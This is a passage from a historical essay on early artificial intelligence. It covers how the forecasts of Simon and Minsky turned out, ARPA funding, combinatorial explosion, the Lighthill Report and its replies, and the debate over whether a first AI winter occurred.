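AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or mocked him, and they were delighted when Mac Hack, a program from MIT, beat him at chess in 1967. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers, but after reading the report, he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct "for roughly the right reasons". He does note that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant that it was impossible with the programming methods of the time. Those statements now look wrong if taken literally, but the criticism of 1960s programs has held up.

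### How the forecasts turned out

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best human player, in a six-game match in May 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The match was not for the official title, but Simon's prediction had allowed for rules that kept computers out. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any person. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, whereas Simon had thought good play depended on examining very few.

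When the prediction about a theorem came true depends on what "discover" and "important" mean. The Logic Theorist's new proof of *2.85 doesn't count, since Whitehead and Russell had already proved the theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, but they devised the proof and the machine checked its many cases. A stronger candidate is the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s, which William McCune's program EQP solved by itself in 1996. Few people outside that branch of algebra had heard of the problem. If it was important enough to count, the prediction came true 29 years late, and if not, it took even longer.

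Simon's evidence on music was that a "competent judge" had found the Illinois program's work aesthetically interesting, which is well short of acceptance by critics. David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence came closer in the 1980s and 1990s, with pieces in the style of Bach and Chopin that fooled some listeners. The prediction had not come true by 1967, and it is hard to name a year when it did, because critics disagreed about the value of these pieces.

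The prediction about psychology also did not come true on time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely place to find early converts. In 1965–66 its computer ran for 83 hours in an average week, 56 of which went to debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969 the centre did no simulations of thinking. Psychologists took up the idea of the mind as a computer in the late 1970s, when they got small computers of their own. Even then, most adopted the vocabulary without writing their theories as programs.

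All the predicted dates for human-level AI passed without anything close to it. By December 2026 AI systems could do much of the intellectual work that Minsky had in mind, so his forecast was too early by perhaps a generation. Simon's prediction that machines would do "any work that a man can do" has still not come true, mainly because robots cannot do most manual jobs, which he had expected to be harder to automate. Today's systems learn most of what they can do from enormous amounts of data, not from extensions of the Logic Theorist's hand-written rules.

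According to Langlois, Simon said in a 1994 interview that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by a factor of four. No computer had yet beaten the champion in a match, so this was a new forecast, for 1997, and it was exactly right. His claim about the other three is much weaker. In 1994 the best candidate for the theorem was the proof about map colouring, in which people had done the discovering. Four years later he told a philosopher, in an exchange published as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), that the predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again. He had a point about what computers would eventually do, but all four predictions missed the deadline he had set.

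### Whether the famous forecasts were typical

The earliest known poll on the question dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reported it in *Nature* in February 1973. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| within 20 years | 27% |
| in 20 to 50 years | 32% |
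| in more than 50 years | 42% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Only about a quarter of the respondents were as hopeful as Simon had been in 1960. The middle answer fell between 1992 and 2022, and the largest group, who expected to wait more than fifty years, turned out to be right. Some respondents may have become more cautious after the setbacks of the late 1960s, so the poll can't show what people thought when Simon and Minsky made their forecasts.

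In his review, Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no date for human-level AI, and he suspects that the sceptics had less reason to write about it. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?"

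But the optimists included the leaders of two of the field's three main centres, Simon and Minsky, and probably the leader of the third, McCarthy. According to one former student, McCarthy founded his Stanford laboratory in the hope of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Such forecasts were fairly normal among the people who received most of the money, though unusual among computer scientists in general.

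### Who paid, and for what

Most of that money came from ARPA. The agency set up its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had taught at MIT and worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman. In 1963 the office began funding Project MAC at MIT, which developed time-sharing and took in Minsky's AI group. Histories usually put the first grant at about $2.2 million and later support at around $3 million a year, though much of this went to time-sharing rather than AI. ARPA also funded McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford and, on a smaller scale at first, the work at Carnegie.

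According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, the office chose well-connected groups without formal competitive review and did not require them to deliver anything specific. Licklider later returned to MIT and ran Project MAC on ARPA's money, then went back to ARPA for a second term. The arrangement was cosy, but it also paid for early computer graphics and the beginnings of the internet. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, but the sums were small compared with those for military computing projects such as the SAGE air defence network.

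The same article comes close to saying that the researchers got this money by promising thinking machines. It argues that AI depended on persuading rich sponsors that "spectacular success was just around the corner". Patrick Winston, who took over the MIT laboratory from Minsky, supported this view in 1982. He recalled that when funds were hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

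But the public forecasts don't fit this explanation very well. Simon gave his speech before ARPA existed, to an audience that didn't award grants, and he wrote his 1960 texts for people interested in management. Minsky's confident prediction appeared in a textbook four years after funding for Project MAC began. If bold predictions had attracted the grants, Carnegie should have received the most money, because Simon made the boldest ones. Instead, most of it went to MIT and Stanford.

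Licklider also had his own reasons for paying for the research. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published in 1960, he described a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That would leave about fifteen years to use the partnership, he wrote, but the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Since he accepted that much uncertainty, his funding did not depend on machines thinking for themselves by a certain date. He wanted computers that people could work with directly, which the armed forces could also use for command and control, and the AI laboratories had many people who could build them.

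Hopes for human-level AI probably helped win funding in private, since Licklider knew the researchers and took their ambitions seriously. But his trust in a few people and the abundance of Cold War research money seem to have mattered more than any forecast. The laboratories' funding was therefore generous but insecure. It depended on a single agency being free to support research without an immediate military use, and Congress restricted that freedom in the early 1970s.

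## Combinatorial explosion, the Lighthill Report and the cuts

Even while ARPA's money lasted, the laboratories faced a technical problem that faster computers did little to solve. If a program has b choices at each step, looking d steps ahead means examining about b^d possibilities. A machine k times as fast can examine k times as many in the same time. Its search therefore goes deeper by

log k / log b steps.

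A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. If a program examines every move, a machine a thousand times as fast can look about 1.94 half-moves further ahead in the same time (log 1,000 / log 35, or 3 / 1.54), which is roughly one more turn for each player. A machine a million times as fast can look just under four half-moves further ahead.

Reducing b helps far more. Chess programs used alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined. This never changes the program's choice of move, and at best it cuts the effective number of choices from 35 to its square root, about six, which doubles the depth of the search. Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes, enough to look just under seven half-moves ahead without pruning and nearly fourteen with perfect pruning. But the growth is still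 exponential, and cutting b further means skipping moves that might be good.

In 1971 Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto gave a reason to doubt that anyone would find a way to avoid combinatorial explosion. He proved that a fast method for one problem, finding values of true and false that make a logical formula true, would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The next year Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems, including some in scheduling and packing, were just as hard. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for them or proved that none exists.

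AI researchers then found that many of their central problems were "NP-complete (or worse)", as the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge put it in a passage quoted by the historian Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*. However, these results concern exact answers in the hardest cases, so a program may still do well on ordinary cases or settle for a good answer instead of the best one. Hao Wang's program proved the theorems in *Principia* quickly because the formulas were short, although no known method is fast for all long formulas of that kind.

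### How Lighthill came to write his report

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, wrote to James Lighthill about AI. The council funded most university science in Britain and was receiving more and more applications from the field. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, had no experience of AI. He worked on his report for 39 days, at £12.60 a day, and delivered it in March 1972. The council published it in early 1973 with four replies, but left out his comments on particular British projects.

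Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used letters between Lighthill and the council to show that the council had steered the apparently independent report from the start. He also traced Lighthill's criticisms to a career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh goes further and says the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI laboratory in Britain.

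There is good evidence that Lighthill was given a steer, though that is not quite the same as being told to reach a particular verdict. There was certainly trouble over Edinburgh, which was pressing for an expensive American computer and whose senior researchers had fallen out. In a 1982 letter that Agar found, Lighthill listed among the benefits of his report that AI at Edinburgh had continued "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

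### Lighthill's case and the replies

Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

| Category | Purpose | Examples | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, advanced automation | replace people at particular tasks | reading print, translation, proving theorems | respectable, but less than researchers had hoped |
| C, computer-based study of the central nervous system | test theories about brains and minds | models of vision, memory and language | much the same, with most of the benefit going to psychology |
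| B, the bridge, or "building robots" | imitate human abilities in ways that help the other two | robots with a hand and a camera, chess, blocks worlds | failing |

Lighthill thought AI made sense as a single field only if the bridging research linked its other two areas. His scheme was oddly similar to one of Michie's. Agar notes that Michie, in an earlier report to the same council, had drawn computing and brain research as the two ends of a dumbbell, joined by a bridge with a question mark on it.

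Lighthill's main technical argument was that researchers had failed to recognise what combinatorial explosion implied. In his view, general methods broke down as the store of knowledge grew, and programs succeeded only when people had built in a lot of detailed knowledge about one subject. His best example of such a program was DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues at Stanford began in 1965. It worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments an instrument breaks it into.

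The number of possible structures grows explosively with the number of atoms. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can join up in 75 ways, while 20 carbons and 42 hydrogens can join up in 366,319. DENDRAL used chemists' rules to rule out most candidates before listing any. One rule concerned ketones, which have a carbon-oxygen group of mass 28 between two other parts. A ketone tends to break on one side of this group or the other, which can produce two different fragments containing the group. Their masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28, because both include the group. Butanone, for example, has a mass of 72 and gives fragments of 43 and 57, which add up to 100. When DENDRAL found such a pair and some supporting signs, it listed only structures containing the group. It then predicted a spectrum for each candidate and ranked the candidates by how well their predicted spectra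 matched the measured one.

Lighthill thought this success counted against AI's larger ambitions, because the intelligence in the heuristics came from people. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex who wrote the longest reply, thought this was irrelevant. The researchers were trying, among other things, to find out how to express knowledge so that a program could use it, whoever supplied the knowledge. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), added that people had known about the explosion "from the beginning" and that a heuristic is normally understood as a device for reducing it. He conceded that some researchers had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics for proving theorems.

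McCarthy was right that researchers had recognised the problem early, since Newell, Shaw and Simon had built the Logic Theorist around heuristics to avoid exhaustive search. But the problem remained unsolved, and the heuristics that worked best were still specific to one subject. Sutherland admitted that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics. Lighthill's description of the programs of 1972 was accurate on this central point, but it didn't follow that research on general methods should stop.

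Lighthill's comparison with ordinary engineering was weaker. He pointed to an automatic landing system for aircraft, developed without AI. Regulators were satisfied that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy answered that the system relied on radio signals and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. He said that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes would need AI, and admitted that AI was nowhere near ready for such problems.

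Lighthill wrote that the best chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur who plays for a county club. He gave most of the credit to the people who had written the formula for judging positions, and credited the computer only with speed and reliability. McCarthy replied that experiments had shown that choosing which moves to examine mattered more than the formula. Programs usually went wrong by missing a line of play rather than by misjudging a position. He had also bet £250 that a program would play much better by 1978. He lost the bet that year, when the Scottish chess master David Levy beat the best program in a match.

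Lighthill added a postscript on SHRDLU because some researchers had told him that it restored their faith in the field. He admired Winograd's thesis, which he found a pleasure to read. But a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about blocks, and he expected combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the methods to a much wider subject. "One swallow does not make a summer," he wrote. Sutherland objected that SHRDLU was not an isolated success, since Winograd had drawn on ten years of basic research, including Hewitt's PLANNER. This explains well where SHRDLU came from but doesn't address whether its methods would extend, and Winograd's later remarks support Lighthill on that point.

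The sharpest disagreement was over category B, the bridge. Lighthill speculated that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth, and Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have no bearing on the value of the work. Sutherland proposed that B should stand for basic research, aimed at finding general principles of intelligent behaviour in machines or animals. Robots were useful for this because they had to deal with the real world. For example, researchers hadn't realised how messy most images are until they connected cameras to computers. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics, not to link aircraft design with the study of bird flight.

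The other two replies were friendlier to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with him and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed group of activities. He also denied that AI deserved credit for all the programming techniques Sutherland listed, some of which were older or had developed elsewhere. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, accepted most of the criticism of AI as technology. He thought AI was mainly valuable for giving psychologists theories precise enough to test, and he suggested the name "cognitive science" for the subjects involved.

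Michie also attacked Lighthill's methods. He said Lighthill had read the leading Americans, including McCarthy and Minsky, without asking for their opinions, and had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its work on robots. In 1973 the BBC televised a debate between the two men at the Royal Institution in London, with McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory on Michie's side. The motion, that the general-purpose robot is a mirage, suited Lighthill because his opponents could defend the research but had no such robot to show.

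### Lighthill's own forecast

Lighthill distrusted other people's predictions, but he made his own for the next 25 years. He expected work on automation and on the brain to advance, especially where researchers stayed close to a particular application or science. He expected work meant to bridge the two to lose prestige and then money, and AI to split up. He also reported a general view that nobody would build a highly general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century.

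In a 1986 interview that Agar cites, Lighthill said that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". His claim was reasonable at the time. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that followed DENDRAL in using specialists' knowledge of a single subject, and researchers in vision, speech and robotics were increasingly holding their own conferences. By 2000, nobody had built the general system.

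By 1997, when the 25 years ended, the record was more mixed. The field had not broken up, and American researchers had founded a national association for it in 1979. Lighthill had called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", but by the mid-1990s machines were reading handwritten cheques and addresses. Shoppers could buy software that took dictation at normal speaking speed. These systems learned from large numbers of examples, though Lighthill had expected little from learning. McCarthy had thought that master-level chess would require programs to recognise patterns as people do, but much of the improvement came from faster search.

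### Effects in Britain

The Lighthill Report did its clearest damage in Britain. A later introduction to it describes "a massive loss of confidence in AI" that lasted almost a decade among senior academics and at the council. The usual accounts give no figure for the money lost. Work continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, so some accounts exaggerate when they describe a complete dismantling of British AI.

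The recovery began in 1982, after Japan had announced a large programme of its own. A review meeting that September led to new money for "intelligent knowledge-based systems", as part of the government's Alvey Programme for computing. The following month Needham, who had sided with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a report that recommended more staff and better facilities for AI at Edinburgh. Lighthill complained that the plan would have AI "dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry.

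Sutherland had given another reason for the weakness of British AI. He thought that much of the research was about seven years behind the Americans, that good training was almost impossible to get, and that there were too few first-class researchers to spend £1 million on at once. Michie disputed this. If Sutherland was right, British AI would have struggled in the 1970s even with a more favourable report.

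### The American cuts

In the United States, the cuts began well before the Lighthill Report. Government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, largely to read Russian documents. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. American funding for machine translation then dried up. Needham agreed that it had failed as technology, but he thought it had taught researchers a good deal about language, including the need to consider grammar and meaning together.

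Congress imposed the next restriction during the Vietnam War, when many people worried about the military's influence on universities. Histories date it to 1969 or 1973. The strictest wording is in section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), often called the Mansfield Amendment after Senator Mike Mansfield. It barred the Defense Department from spending that act's funds on research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The act covered only the 1970 fiscal year. In October 1970, *Public Law 91-441* (1970) replaced this with a much looser test, under which the Secretary of Defense only had to judge that the research had a "potential relationship" to a military function. Haigh dates the limit on ARPA to 1973, but any law of that year would have added to existing restrictions.

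The 1969 rule had little direct effect on AI. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reported in *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) that the Army, Navy and Air Force had disqualified 434 of the roughly 6,600 projects under review. About half of these had 1970 funding, totaling $8.8 million, or 2% of that year's basic research funds. ARPA interpreted the rule broadly and disqualified none of its own projects. Officials told the auditors that the right phrases could make nearly any research look relevant to the military.

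The indirect effect was probably larger. ARPA's managers now had to name at least one military use for each project, which made it harder to fund a laboratory and let it choose its own problems. The agency's support for Shakey ended in 1972, and the robot's builders moved on to a program that would guide a novice through repairing machinery. Hans Moravec, a student at Stanford in the 1970s, later recalled talk at the agency of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts, worth $2 million a year, to almost nothing. His account is second-hand and doesn't establish how much any laboratory lost.

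The best-known quarrel was over research on speech understanding. In 1971 ARPA began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand spoken sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, which makes it hard to argue that the agency had given up on AI after 1969. ARPA seems to have let the programme run its course and then declined to pay for another, since Carnegie Mellon University (formerly the Carnegie Institute) demonstrated two systems in 1976, when the programme was due to end. According to a popular account, the agency felt cheated by Carnegie Mellon and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974, but this seems less likely.

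One of the two systems, Harpy, came closest to the original targets. Its designers had built every sentence it could accept, and the ways of pronouncing each word, into a single network. As it processed speech, Harpy followed only the paths that scored close to the best one. This kept combinatorial explosion under control, but Harpy could recognize only sentences that fitted its restricted grammar. The researchers could reasonably claim to have met most of the specification, but the agency had hoped for a system that a pilot could talk to, and it could reasonably object that Harpy was not much use in a cockpit.

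### Whether there was a first AI winter

It is doubtful that Lighthill's report had much effect on American funding. In the standard account, it destroyed support for AI in Britain, made American funders ask harder questions, and so began an "AI winter" that lasted from 1974 to 1980. But the American cuts to machine translation and Shakey, and the rule on military relevance, all came before the report. Haigh finds it unclear whether an attack on one controversial British laboratory affected funding elsewhere. The report may have given sceptics in Washington something to quote, but they already had their own reasons for doubt.

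Haigh also questions whether there was a winter. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. The ACM itself grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the general growth of computing doesn't explain the increase. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

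These figures measure interest in AI rather than funding. Some SIGART members probably only wanted to follow the news, and membership could easily have risen while ARPA's largest contracts shrank. Haigh allows for this and suggests that the cuts fell mainly on a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave many of the speeches and wrote many of the memoirs. His evidence rules out a general collapse of the field, but we would need a history of those laboratories' budgets to know how much the cuts hurt them. The term "winter" reasonably describes British AI after 1973 but is misleading for AI as a whole.
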